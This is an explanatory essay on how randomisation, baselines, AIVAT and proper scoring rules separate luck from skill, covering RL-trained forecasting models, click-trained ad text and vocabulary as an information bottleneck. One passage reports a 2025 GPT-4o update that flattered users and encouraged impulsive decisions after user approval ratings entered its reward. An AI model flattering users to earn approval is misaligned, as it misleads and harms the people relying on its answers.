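If the records showed which customers were at risk, an analyst could compare at-risk customers who got the discount with at-risk customers who didn't. Here, every at-risk customer got it, so there is nobody to compare them with. Even if the staff had missed a few, the analyst might not be able to identify them, because the staff may have judged the risk from a tone of voice that no one wrote down.

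Randomisation solves this problem. The company tosses a coin for each at-risk customer and offers the discount only on heads. The two groups then differ only by chance in loyalty, mood and every other trait, recorded or not. The 25-point difference between the customers becomes zero on average, leaving ordinary noise, which more data does reduce. By the sample-size formula, detecting the true effect of 5 points takes about 1,370 customers in each group. Withholding the discount from one group loses about 69 customers who would have stayed with it.

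A policy trained by reinforcement learning runs a similar experiment whenever it samples its output. Given the same information about a customer, it will sometimes offer a discount and sometimes not, and chance alone determines which. Policy-gradient training on the policy's own actions therefore avoids this kind of confounding. This protection is lost when the policy learns from records of staff decisions, because the records omit the staff's reasons. It is also lost if the policy comes to make the same offer every time, because no rollout then shows the alternative.

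Randomising a choice doesn't control how other people react to it. In the earlier two-drug example, assigning the drugs by coin toss would make the two groups of patients similar, but nurses who know who is on drug B could still make it look better by watching those patients more closely. For this reason, medical trials often hide from staff which treatment each patient is getting.

### Subtracting luck

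A randomised comparison is right on average but can still be very noisy. Some of the noise comes from events the learner can observe afterwards, and the learner can subtract their effect.

*Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a girl called Alice who joins a football game with children she has never met. She plays badly, but her teammate Megan is excellent and scores the winning goal. An ordinary policy-gradient learner in Alice's place would become more likely to repeat all of Alice's mistakes. Its baseline wouldn't correct for Megan's skill, because the learner didn't know before the game how good she was.

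Suppose that a win is worth +1 and a loss −1, and that Alice's team would normally win half its games but wins 90% with a player like Megan. Before the game, the expected reward is 0, so a win gives Alice an advantage of +1. With Megan, the expected reward is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the advantage is only +0.2. Mesnard and colleagues call this a hindsight baseline:

$$A_t=G_t-V(X_t,\Phi_t)$$

$G_t$ is the reward from step $t$ onwards, $X_t$ is what the learner knew when it acted, and $\Phi_t$ is what it found out later. The learner can subtract from $G_t$ a baseline that depends on both $X_t$ and $\Phi_t$. This provably leaves the average update unchanged if $\Phi_t$ is independent of the action, given $X_t$. The variance of the advantage is then never higher than with an ordinary baseline, which uses only $X_t$, and it can be much lower.

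The independence condition is essential because a baseline that includes an effect of the action would take away credit the action deserves. Megan's skill meets the condition because nothing Alice did could change it. The goal may not, since Megan might have scored from Alice's pass. Similarly, a shop judging a new price can allow for a rainy week, because its prices don't affect the weather, but it can't safely allow for a competitor's price cut, which may have been a response to the new price.

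Mesnard and colleagues trained a network to find suitable information by itself. The network learns to summarise the whole rollout, including what happened after the action, in a way that predicts the reward. A second network predicts from this summary which action the learner took, and training penalises the summary if it improves that prediction.

Mesnard and colleagues tested their method on a task where an agent sees a number and earns more the closer its own choice is to that number. They added random noise to the reward and gave the agent feedback that mixed information about the number, the choice and the noise. As the noise grew, ordinary policy gradients did much worse, while the new method was mostly unaffected. But the new method did worse with very little noise than with more, because its summary of the feedback still contained some information about the action, so it counted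 part of the effect of the agent's choice as luck. When they weakened the penalty for including this information, performance fell sharply. A learner that attributes everything to luck calculates an advantage of zero for every action and learns nothing.

*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) describes a more recent method whose relative performance also depends on the amount of noise. In a 100-step task, it outperformed all the alternatives when the rewards were very noisy, because taking the difference between the real and imagined results cancels the noise they share. With less noise, the methods ranked differently.

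### Luck in poker

Researchers can measure this problem exactly in poker. In 2015, the program Claudico played 80,000 hands against four professionals over seven days. It lost by more than 9 big blinds (the larger of the two compulsory bets) per 100 hands, which professionals consider a huge margin. Even so, the result was only on the edge of statistical significance, according to *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016).

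Their method, also called AIVAT, corrects the result for the luck of the cards. In its simplest form, the corrected result is

$$\hat v=v+\sum_{c}\Bigl(\mathbb{E}_a[u(a)]-u(o_c)\Bigr)$$

where $v$ is the number of chips won, $o_c$ is the card that came at deal $c$, and $u$ is an estimate of how much the player's position is worth after a given card. The expectation is over all the cards that could have come. If a position is worth 20 chips on average before the last card and 100 after it, the formula subtracts 80 chips of luck.

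If the odds of each card are correct, these corrections average to zero whatever the estimates in $u$ are. Poor estimates remove less noise but don't favour either player. AIVAT makes the same kind of correction for a player's own random choices, such as whether to bluff, if the probabilities behind them are known. It also averages over the other private cards the player could have held.

In two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, correcting for the cards alone reduced the standard deviation by 18%, and the full method reduced it by just over 68%. The number of hands needed is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so the full method needs only about a tenth as many. *PokerSkill* (2026) reports a larger reduction in hands when testing language models at poker, where 5,000 corrected hands gave the same precision as about 150,000 uncorrected ones.

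The correction can even reverse the apparent result. Kim and Sandholm (2026) recount in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* that the program Pluribus finished a match against five professionals with an overall loss, but AIVAT showed that it had played better than they had. They also found that the method can be abused. By adjusting the value estimates after seeing the hands from this match, they made every player appear to win more than two big blinds per hand, which is impossible because one player's gain is another's loss. Anyone using AIVAT must therefore choose the estimates before looking at the results.

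AIVAT's main requirement, knowing the probability of each chance event, is hard to meet outside games. A shuffled deck has known odds, but nobody knows the true probability that a competitor will cut its prices next month. A company that guesses 10% when the right figure is 30% will subtract the wrong amount from every result, and collecting more results won't remove the error. The company knows the exact odds only for its own random choices, such as the coin toss for the discount or the tokens sampled from a language model.

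### People also judge decisions by their results

Human graders can make these errors too, even when they are asked to judge the decision itself. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician chose a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but that kills 8% of patients. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when they read that the operation had succeeded, and −0.05 when they read that the man had died. When Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether the outcome should count, seven said no, but their ratings still depended on it.

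The effect also appeared with simple bets, where no one could suspect that the decision-maker had inside information. Forty people rated a man who gave up a guaranteed $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, they rated his decision 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. People who took the guaranteed $200 also got a better rating when the bet would have lost than when it would have won.

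Another experiment separated the quality of a student's reasoning from the result. The student twice chose one of two decks to draw a card from, and won $20 for each red card. One deck had equal numbers of red and black cards, and the mix in the other was unknown. In one version, the student tried the unknown deck first and then switched. Switching made sense after a black card, which suggested that the unknown deck held more black cards than red, but not after a red card. Yet among people who read that the student had won both times, and so had switched after a red card, 13 became more willing to let the student choose for them and only 1 became less willing. Among those who read that the student had lost both times, 3 became more willing and 12 less.

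*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart-operation case with 692 people, each of whom read about only one outcome. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. Unlike the students in 1988, most participants thought the outcome should count. But even among the 44 who thought it shouldn't, ratings were higher after a success.

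Baron and Hershey accept that outcomes are sometimes good evidence. An outcome can be a clue to what the decision-maker knew, and the outcomes of many similar decisions show which choices tend to work. A policy learning from rewards needs this evidence because it doesn't know the odds in advance. Once the odds are known, as with the operation's 8% risk, one more death or recovery adds no information about whether the decision was good. A training program could then reward the decision with its average result, which would remove the luck. If people grade the decisions instead, hiding the outcome from them would keep outcome bias out of the reward.

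### What happens during a delay

A delayed result gives other causes more time to affect it. Mesnard and colleagues separated this effect from the delay itself. In their task, an agent can pick up a key in one room, collect ten apples in the next, and then open a door if it has the key. The key earns nothing, and opening the door is worth 1. When every apple was also worth 1, a standard method with a learned value function solved the task perfectly. When the value of the apples varied at random between 1 and 10, the same method needed about three billion steps to open the door 80% of the time. Both versions delayed the door's reward, so the noise from the apples caused the difference. With a hindsight baseline, the agent quickly and consistently learned to fetch the key.

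A delay in measuring the discount's result can make its effect much harder to detect. Suppose the company measures the result after a year, and 40% of the at-risk customers who were still there after the discount trial have since left for unrelated reasons, such as moving abroad. The share remaining is then 42% with the discount and 39% without it. The difference has shrunk from 5 points to 3, and detecting it takes about 4,200 customers in each group instead of 1,370.

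A delay can also introduce bias, even in a randomised trial. Over a year, account managers may notice which customers got no discount and call them more often. If the calls persuade enough of those customers to stay, the discount will appear useless.

During the same year, the company will probably make other decisions about the same customers, such as a price rise in March and a shorter contract in June. If everyone gets both changes, the company can't tell from the annual result how much each contributed. It can avoid this by tossing a separate coin for each decision and each customer. The tosses for each decision divide the customers into two comparable groups, so the company can test the discount, the price rise and the contract on the same people at once.

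## Training language models on real outcomes

The phone company needs a coin toss to measure the effect of its discount because each customer shows the result of only one choice. Forecasts don't have this problem. If a policy gives rain tomorrow a 70% chance and it rains, the rain also shows how well a forecast of 10% or 99% would have done. The forecast doesn't affect the weather, so one result can score every possible forecast.

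A model that chooses actions gets feedback only on the actions it takes. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) gives the example of a system that sends each incoming message to one of several units. If it picks the wrong unit, the result shows that the choice was wrong, but not which unit would have been right.

This makes forecasting a much easier place to start learning from real outcomes. A training program can sample eight forecasts of one event and score them all against the same result, so all eight are subject to the same luck. Comparing actions this way usually requires a simulator. The policy can also train on past events without waiting for results, as long as it can't find out how they ended. Luck still misleads the policy on single events, because when something with an 80% chance doesn't happen, the lowest forecast earns the highest reward.

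### Scoring a probability

The reward has to be highest, on average, when the forecast equals the true probability, and some natural choices of reward don't meet this condition. Let $y$ be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and suppose the reward is minus the distance between the forecast $p$ and $y$. For an event with an 80% chance, a forecast of 80% gets an average reward of −0.32, while a forecast of 100% gets −0.20. A policy trained on this reward would learn to forecast 0% or 100%, even for uncertain events.

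A scoring rule is proper if no forecast earns a higher average reward than the true probability, and strictly proper if every other forecast earns less. The two most common strictly proper rules are the Brier score and the logarithmic score:

$$S_{\text{Brier}}(p,y)=-(p-y)^2\qquad\qquad S_{\text{log}}(p,y)=y\ln p+(1-y)\ln(1-p)$$

The log score is the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to what happened. Researchers usually report the Brier score without the minus sign, so lower is better. Perfect foresight then scores 0, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

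If the event's true probability is $q$, the average Brier reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[S_{\text{Brier}}]=-(p-q)^2-q(1-q)$$

The first term is the policy's error and the second is luck, which no forecast can remove. Even a perfect forecaster has an average Brier score of 0.16 on events with an 80% chance of happening. The log score splits the same way, into the Kullback–Leibler divergence between $q$ and $p$ and the entropy of the event.

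The training program never receives $q$, only whether the event happened. Suppose each event has a 60% chance, and one forecaster always says 60% while another always says 70%. The first forecaster's Brier score is better by 0.01 on average, but the second scores better whenever the event happens, which is about 60% of the time. Detecting the average difference with 80% power takes about 750 events, even when both forecasters predict the same ones.

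### A model trained on betting questions

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events. For each question, they picked a random date between its opening and its scheduled close, and gave the model news headlines from before that date. The model reasoned about the question and stated a probability, and its reward was the negative Brier score. The training data contained about 10,000 Polymarket questions. Later runs added 100,000 questions generated by the company Lightning Rod Labs.

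The best forecasts were averages of seven attempts by a model trained with ReMax, a policy-gradient method that subtracts a baseline from each reward. In the published paper, these forecasts had a Brier score of 0.190, compared with 0.202 for OpenAI's o1, a leading reasoning model at the time, and 0.151 for market prices when each forecast was made. In another version of the paper, the scores on about 3,300 test questions were 0.193, 0.197 and 0.162 respectively, and the difference from o1 could have been due to chance. The trained model therefore at least matched o1, but the market was clearly better than both.

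Part of every Brier score is luck, so the market's score is a fairer benchmark than a perfect score of zero. In the version with 3,300 questions, the model scored 0.214 before training. Training on the first 10,000 questions lowered this to 0.197, closing about a third of the gap to the market. Adding the 100,000 generated questions lowered it only to 0.195, a difference that could be chance. A shortage of questions therefore doesn't fully explain the lack of further progress, although generated questions may be less useful than real ones.

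Calibration improved more. Calibration error is the average gap between the forecast probabilities and how often the events happened, measured after sorting the forecasts into ten groups. Training with ReMax and averaging the forecasts reduced it from 0.118 to 0.042, about the same as the market's and less than half of o1's 0.090. But a forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing much about individual events. If 30% of questions end in a yes, answering 30% every time gives perfect calibration but doesn't separate likely events from unlikely ones.

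Turtel and colleagues also simulated bets against the market, buying one share per question at the quoted price plus one cent. The model's bets made $52 on stakes of $433. Nearly all the profit came from questions priced between 40 and 60 cents, where the outcome was most uncertain according to the market. Bets in that range won 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied, but bets at prices closer to zero or a dollar did no better than chance. This suggests that the model's forecasts contained some information that the prices didn't, even though the prices were more accurate overall. A real trader might earn less, because large bets move the price.

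Some training runs produced extreme forecasts or garbled text. With standard GRPO, 39.3% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. One answer ended with "unless I'm missing something, the probability is 1." When Turtel and colleagues removed GRPO's division by the standard deviation, only 7.9% of forecasts were this extreme, but the model sometimes switched between English and Chinese or stopped in the middle of a word. They added penalties for gibberish, stray foreign text and missing explanations, which reduced both problems in the larger run.

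### Why dividing by the standard deviation causes overconfidence

In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) showed that GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards can by itself cause extreme forecasts. They first used an artificial task of 10,000 questions in 20 categories, each with its own random probability of a yes. A very small model had to learn these probabilities by choosing numbers between 1% and 99%. With standard GRPO, the model ended up at 1% for every category below 50% and at 99% for every category above. Its calibration error was 0.24, compared with 0.002 without the division. Errors were also 0.005 or less with PPO and with REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, which subtracts the average reward of the other attempts but doesn't divide.

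The same thing happened with real laboratory results. Biologists had used the gene-targeting technique CRISPR to turn down the activity of about 2,000 genes, one at a time, and recorded how the cells changed. Bereket and Leskovec trained Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter language model, to predict whether turning down a given gene would strongly affect a given feature of the cells. On genes the model hadn't trained on, the calibration error was 0.29 with standard GRPO and at most 0.04 with the alternatives.

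All the methods were right 67% or 68% of the time when every forecast above 50% counted as a yes, so a developer who checked only accuracy wouldn't have noticed the calibration problem. The size of the calibration gap depends on when training stopped. Standard GRPO's score on validation data began to fall early, but Bereket and Leskovec kept training to see where it would settle. They had also chosen equal numbers of strong effects and non-effects. Strong effects are actually rare, so the model's probabilities would be too high for a typical gene.

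To see how the division does this, suppose an event has an 80% chance and GRPO uses the log score to compare two forecasts of it, 0.8 and 0.99.

| | Event happens (80%) | Event doesn't happen (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log score of the 0.8 forecast | −0.22 | −1.61 | −0.50 |
| Log score of the 0.99 forecast | −0.01 | −4.61 | −0.93 |
| Advantage of 0.99, without dividing | +0.11 | −1.50 | −0.21 |
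| Advantage of 0.99, after dividing | +1 | −1 | +0.60 |

The 0.99 forecast usually does slightly better, but when the event doesn't happen, it loses about 14 times its usual gain. Since a gain is only four times as likely as a loss, the advantage is negative on average, and training favours the true probability. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the gain and the loss equal in size, so only their frequency matters, and training favours the bolder forecast whenever the event is more likely than not. With a group of two, the Brier score gives the same +0.60.

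Dividing by the standard deviation does much less harm in mathematics. The correct answer stays the same from one group of attempts to the next, so the division changes how much each problem counts but not which answers training favours. When the outcome is uncertain, the standard deviation depends on what happened, so dividing by it changes how much a success counts relative to a failure.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, extended this analysis to events with more than two possible outcomes. They showed that for large groups, standard GRPO moves the policy's forecasts as if the probability of outcome $k$ were

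$$\tilde q_k=\frac{q_k/\sigma_k}{\sum_j q_j/\sigma_j}$$

Here $q_k$ is the outcome's real probability given the evidence the policy has read, and $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of the rewards when outcome $k$ occurs. GRPO adds a tiny constant to each $\sigma$ to avoid dividing by zero. If half of a large group forecasts 0.8 and the other half 0.99, the formula turns a true probability of 80% into about 98%. With several outcomes, the distortion may instead flatten the forecast or move probability from one outcome to another. In their experiments, as in the CRISPR study, dividing by the standard deviation made the probabilities worse but hardly affected how often the outcome the policy rated most likely was right.

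### Keeping the result hidden

Predicting past events trains and tests a model's forecasting skill only if the model can't look up the results. Information from after the forecast date can reach the model in several ways, and researchers call this leakage.

A model's original training text may already cover the event it is being trained to forecast, a risk that the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) points out. Developers avoid this risk by choosing events that happened after the model's release. For example, Ye and colleagues trained a model released in July 2025 on forecasts dated from August 2025 onwards.

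Search results are harder to control because a web page can change after its publication date. Turtel and colleagues cut off all news at midnight before the day of the forecast. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (2025) describes a stricter rule, under which the model gets only stored articles published at least a month before the event was settled. Levy (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, gave some of the models a tool for reading Wikipedia's revisions, which can show a page as it stood on a given date.

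Training on later events can also help a model predict earlier ones. A model trained on the result of a November election will more easily forecast the polls from June. For this reason, Turtel and colleagues used only training questions whose answers were known before the earliest test question.

Training repeatedly on the same questions causes a related problem. Turtel and colleagues went through the questions in chronological order and only once, because they found that further passes led to severe overfitting, meaning the model did well on questions it had already seen but not on new ones. On a second pass, the model can earn a high reward by remembering what happened. A remembered answer in mathematics is at least correct, but if an event had an 80% chance and didn't happen, a model that remembers the result learns to treat the event as impossible.

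However, Bereket and Leskovec made 16 passes over their gene experiments, and the three methods without the division were still well calibrated on new genes. They guarded against overfitting by selecting the version with the best score on separate validation data. News questions may also be easier to memorise, since many concern the same few elections, companies and people. Neither paper compares different numbers of passes in detail, so it's unclear how many times a developer can safely reuse a set of outcomes.

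### More forecasting experiments

Several groups have since trained larger models in a similar way. *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, published by Thinking Machines, describes how the forecasting company Mantic trained gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on about 10,000 questions. Mantic used the Brier score as the reward, without GRPO's division. The model's score rose from 38.6 to 45.8 on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. This was slightly above the best general-purpose models in the comparison. Further training brought no improvement.

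Part of that gain may be leakage, because the training questions covered August 2024 to December 2025, while the test questions came from a tournament in the second quarter of 2025. The model therefore trained on some events that happened after those it had to forecast. The gain also depended on good evidence. When Mantic trained the model without its research reports and forecasting tools, the score rose by only 3 points.

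In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on resolved events and reported that its Brier score improved by 27% and its calibration error halved. The trained model also outperformed a model from the same family that was seven times larger.

The choice of scoring rule seems to matter less than avoiding the division. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), the same group and other researchers trained gpt-oss-120b on 7,076 questions with each of five strictly proper scoring rules. On 965 new questions, the untrained model had a Brier score of 0.186, compared with 0.204 for always forecasting 28.5%, the share of those questions that resolved yes. Training with the Brier score lowered the model's score to 0.165, and training with the log score gave almost exactly the same result. Calibration error was slightly lower with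 the log score, at 0.043 compared with 0.057 with the Brier score.

One of the five rules did clearly worse. It gives most weight to whether a forecast falls on the right side of 50% and little to differences between, say, 5% and 15%. A model trained with it scored 0.173, with a calibration error of 0.095. All five rules reward the true probability in theory, but this one provides little training signal for learning those finer differences. Most comparisons use a single training run per rule, so the smaller differences between rules may be due to chance.

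Mantic found the Brier score more stable in training than the log score. A likely reason is that a forecast can lose at most 1 point under the Brier score, while losses under the log score have no limit. A 99% forecast for an event that doesn't happen loses 0.98 points under the Brier score and 4.6 under the log score, so a few surprises can dominate an update when the log score is used.

The quality of the questions matters too. *Curating the Future* describes generating questions from daily news that require the model to name an answer instead of estimating the probability of a yes. Training on the raw questions made the models worse, and it helped only after the questions were carefully selected. A vague or wrong reference answer is a verifier error, and news articles don't always settle a question clearly.

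In these studies, the developers usually chose the evidence in advance. Ye and colleagues instead trained a model to search for its own evidence, and had it forecast each event on several dates before the result was known. This turned 1,028 events into 3,965 forecasting tasks, but didn't create more independent results. If an unlikely candidate wins an election, every forecast of that election moves the model in the same misleading direction. Training on several dates still worked better than training on one.

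Training lowered their model's Brier score on 230 new events from 0.731 to 0.626, and the model picked the right outcome 50.5% of the time, up from 41.6%. These Brier scores are higher than the earlier ones because the questions could have many possible answers and the score adds up the errors for all of them. The untrained model did only slightly better than giving every answer the same probability, which scored 0.771.

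A forecast can be poor because the model missed an important article or because it misjudged the probability given what it read. With a strictly proper score, the average loss compared with an ideal forecaster equals the sum of these two errors. To tell them apart, Ye and colleagues had the trained and untrained models forecast from each other's evidence. The trained model was better both at finding evidence and at turning it into a probability.

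### Waiting for tomorrow's results

All of these models were trained on past events, but in *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a system that trains on events that haven't happened yet, so the results can't leak. Every day at 20:00, it uses 72 websites to collect questions that should be settled by the next day, such as what the highest temperature in Dallas will be. It typically finds about 2,000 suitable questions and selects 500 across a range of subjects. The policy searches the web and makes four forecasts for each question, and the system stores the complete rollouts without a reward.

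At 20:30 the following evening, the system looks up the results, calculates a Brier reward for each stored forecast and updates the policy with GRPO. The system has to store the rollouts because policy-gradient training adjusts the probabilities of the tokens that the policy generated, including its search queries.

Han and colleagues trained three models with three to eight billion parameters for eight days and tested each day's version on the same 500 new questions. Accuracy, Brier score and calibration generally improved from day to day. The trained models also did better on multiple-choice and numerical questions, although they had trained only on yes-or-no questions. In some cases, they beat GPT-5.4 with web search.

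The policy may have learned partly to copy other forecasters, because the system didn't block prediction markets from its searches. Finding and repeating a market price is a useful skill, but it works only for questions people are already betting on.

Even with a delay of one day, the system couldn't find the result on schedule for an average of 35.65% of questions over five days of observation, and it discarded them. Some results were missing because websites were slow, which adds no bias if the slowness is unrelated to the result. Others were missing because events had been postponed or cancelled. If a product launch is delayed, discarding the question removes a case that would help correct an overoptimistic forecaster.

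After these losses, about 320 questions a day remain, which yield nearly 1,300 scored forecasts. At that rate, the system would need around 11 years to collect as many attempts as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training used. Asking more questions a day would shorten that time, but each round of results would take just as long to arrive.

### Learning from clicks and approval

Companies that train models on real outcomes usually have many users and see the outcomes quickly. Meta's advertising business has both advantages. Its software suggests new wordings for an advertiser's text, and each person who sees an ad either clicks on it or doesn't. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained AdLlama, a seven-billion-parameter model, on these clicks.

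AdLlama learned from a reward model trained on past click data, not directly from new clicks. Meta collected old ads that advertisers had run in several wordings with the same image and target audience, and trained the reward model to predict which wording in each pair had the higher click rate. It then used PPO to train AdLlama to write texts that the reward model scored highly, with a penalty for long texts.

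This method deals with much of the noise before the policy's training starts. Each wording's click rate averages the reactions of many people, and comparing two wordings of the same ad removes differences between products, much as a baseline does. Jiang and colleagues also tried predicting click rates directly, but that reward model was worse at ranking similar texts. However, Meta's delivery system favours wordings that perform well, so two versions of an ad may reach different people. This can confound the comparison in a way that a randomised experiment would avoid.

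Meta then ran a ten-week randomised test in 2024, giving 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or an earlier model trained to imitate good ads. Advertisers with AdLlama had a click rate 6.7% higher in relative terms. If the models were equally good, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 3% of the time ($p=0.0296$), and the true gain could plausibly be from under 1% to about 13%. Even with this many advertisers, the improvement was barely detectable.

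Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more versions of their ads. This gave Meta's delivery system more to choose from, which could raise the click rate even if the average text were no better. The test measures the benefit of giving advertisers the model, and some of that benefit may have come from the extra versions.

Jiang and colleagues say that most advertisers ultimately want purchases rather than clicks, but that purchases are too rare, and therefore too noisy, to train on. Suppose that 2% of viewers click and 0.1% buy. By the sample-size formula, detecting a relative improvement of 6.7% takes about 170,000 views of each text for clicks and 3.5 million for purchases. Training on clicks takes about a twentieth as many views in this example, but it would also reward a text that attracts curious people who never buy anything. Krishnan's prototype, which learns from engagement with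 posts on the social network Bluesky, has the same weakness and has not yet been fully evaluated.

The code editor Cursor gets even faster feedback. Its Tab feature suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts or ignores. In September 2025, the company reported that it was training Tab's model on these reactions. Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day, and Cursor could release a new version and collect the data for the next update within about two hours.

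Cursor explained the reward with a simple example in which an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and making no suggestion 0. If a suggestion has a probability $a$ of acceptance, showing it earns on average

$$0.75a-0.25(1-a)=a-0.25$$

so the policy should stay silent when the probability is below 25%. According to Cursor, the new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Part of that increase must come from leaving out weak suggestions, so it doesn't show how much better the remaining ones became. Acceptance also comes before the programmer has tested the code. A suggestion with a hidden bug earns the same reward as a correct one, and a suggestion the model withheld produces no feedback at all.

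OpenAI had a more serious problem with user approval in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, agreed with their doubts and encouraged their anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. The company later said that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI didn't publish the number of ratings or test how much of the flattery came from the ratings alone.

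OpenAI had compared the new version with the old one before the full release, and users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the favourable numbers, and it had no specific test for flattery. A randomised comparison can show which version people prefer, but not whether the preferred answers are true or good for them. Someone who gets enthusiastic support for a bad business plan may give the answer a thumbs-up and lose money a year later, long after the rating was used to train the model.

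## Why words keep useful distinctions

Every model in these experiments was trained on a huge amount of text before it received its first real outcome. People with experience of noisy results wrote much of that text, so a model may begin with some of what they learned.

A forum commenter on Sutton's interview thinks that language is partly optimised to pick up signal and skip noise. The word "red" helps people pick ripe fruit, and "expired" helps anyone about to eat something, but nobody uses the philosophers' word "grue" because it is useless. The commenter adds that language also contains some noise, and is very unsure how much this matters for language models. If the argument is right, a model doesn't have to discover from rewards alone which features of a situation deserve attention, because its vocabulary already picks out many of them.

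### Green and grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented "grue" to show that past observations alone don't determine what to expect next. An object is grue if it is green and someone observes it before a chosen future time, such as the start of 2040, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before then. An object doesn't have to change colour to be grue.

Every emerald observed so far is green, and therefore also grue. These observations fit both the claim that all emeralds are green and the claim that all emeralds are grue. The claims differ only about emeralds first observed after the start of 2040, which should be green according to the first claim and blue according to the second. Nearly everyone trusts the first prediction, and Goodman asked what justifies that trust.

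A word isn't defective just because its definition mentions a time, which is one objection to "grue" discussed in *Goodman’s new riddle of induction* (Speaks, 2006). "Expired" depends on a date and is useful for that reason. Whether a definition needs a date also depends on which words the speaker starts with. Goodman paired "grue" with "bleen", which applies to objects that are blue if observed before the chosen time, here 2040, and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with these two words would have to define "green" as grue if observed before 2040 and bleen otherwise.

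Goodman's own answer was entrenchment. When two claims fit the evidence equally well, he preferred the one whose words people have used more in past predictions. People have used "green" in many predictions and "grue" in none. *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* (2022) rejects this as a solution. One difficulty is that entrenchment describes which predictions people trust but doesn't explain why predictions made with familiar words should turn out to be right.

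As the forum comment suggests, part of the explanation may be that words became familiar because they worked. A version of "grue" with its date set in 1900 would have misled its users that year, giving them a reason to drop it. But the version dated 2040 has so far worked exactly as well as "green". Concluding that it will fail as the older version would have means reasoning from the past to the future again, which is what Goodman wanted to justify. Usefulness can therefore explain why words suit the world their speakers have lived in, but it doesn't guarantee that they will still suit that world if it changes.

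(Linguists use "grue" differently. For Hardy, Werner and colleagues (2023), in *Sunlight exposure cannot explain “grue” languages*, it is a single word covering both green and blue, with no date involved. Languages with such a word do exist.)

### A vocabulary as a bottleneck

A method called the information bottleneck makes the idea of a useful word precise. Let $M$ be what a speaker has in mind, such as the exact shade of a fruit, $W$ the word the speaker chooses, and $Y$ something worth knowing, such as whether the fruit is ripe. The best vocabulary is the rule $q(w\mid m)$ for choosing words that solves

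$$\min_{q(w\mid m)}\; I(M;W)-\beta\,I(W;Y)$$

The first term is the complexity of the vocabulary, measured as the number of bits a word carries about the exact shade. More and finer words increase it. The second term is the number of bits a word carries about ripeness, and $\beta$ sets how much complexity each of those bits is worth. When $\beta$ is 1 or less, a single word for everything is best. As $\beta$ grows, more distinctions justify the complexity they add.

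Suppose a fruit comes in four equally common shades, two reddish and two greenish. A fruit of either reddish shade has a 0.9 chance of being ripe, and a fruit of either greenish shade has a 0.1 chance. Half of all fruits are ripe, so without looking at the colour there is one bit of uncertainty about whether a fruit is ripe. Knowing the exact shade reduces this to 0.47 bits, so the shade carries 0.53 bits of information about ripeness. The table compares four vocabularies.

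| Vocabulary | Bits about the shade (complexity) | Bits about ripeness |
|---|---|---|
| One word for all four shades | 0 | 0 |
| One word for the reddish shades, one for the greenish | 1 | 0.53 |
| Two words, each covering one reddish and one greenish shade | 1 | 0 |
| A word for each shade | 2 | 0.53 |

Grouping similar shades together keeps all the information that shade gives about ripeness, with half the complexity of using four words. The crossed grouping is just as complex, but the listener learns nothing about ripeness from it because half of the fruits under each word are ripe. Only one of the three ways to sort four shades into two pairs is useful here. A child who learns the words "red" and "green" learns the useful grouping without having to taste fruit.

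Fewer categories also make the chances easier to learn. Someone who tastes 25 fruits of each shade can estimate that shade's chance of ripeness with a standard error of about 6 percentage points. With two words, each estimate uses 50 fruits and the standard error falls to about 4 points.

This advantage can remain when the grouping isn't quite right. Suppose the true chances of being ripe are 95% and 85% for the reddish shades, and 15% and 5% for the greenish ones. Using two words instead of the exact shades then loses only 0.02 bits of information about ripeness. If the taster has tried 17 or fewer fruits of each shade, one shared estimate per word has a lower squared error on average than a separate estimate for each shade, but from 18 fruits on, the separate estimates are better. A coarse vocabulary therefore helps most when results are few or noisy, and makes estimates less accurate once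 enough results accumulate.

### Colour words in 110 languages

Colour is a convenient test because people can see millions of colours but name very few. According to MIT, some languages have only three colour categories, while languages of industrialised societies have up to 10 or 12. The best data come from the World Color Survey, in which speakers of 110 languages named 330 coloured chips. *Methodology for using a Bayesian nonparametric model to uncover universal patterns* reports that the survey averaged 24 speakers per language, all from pre-industrial societies without writing.

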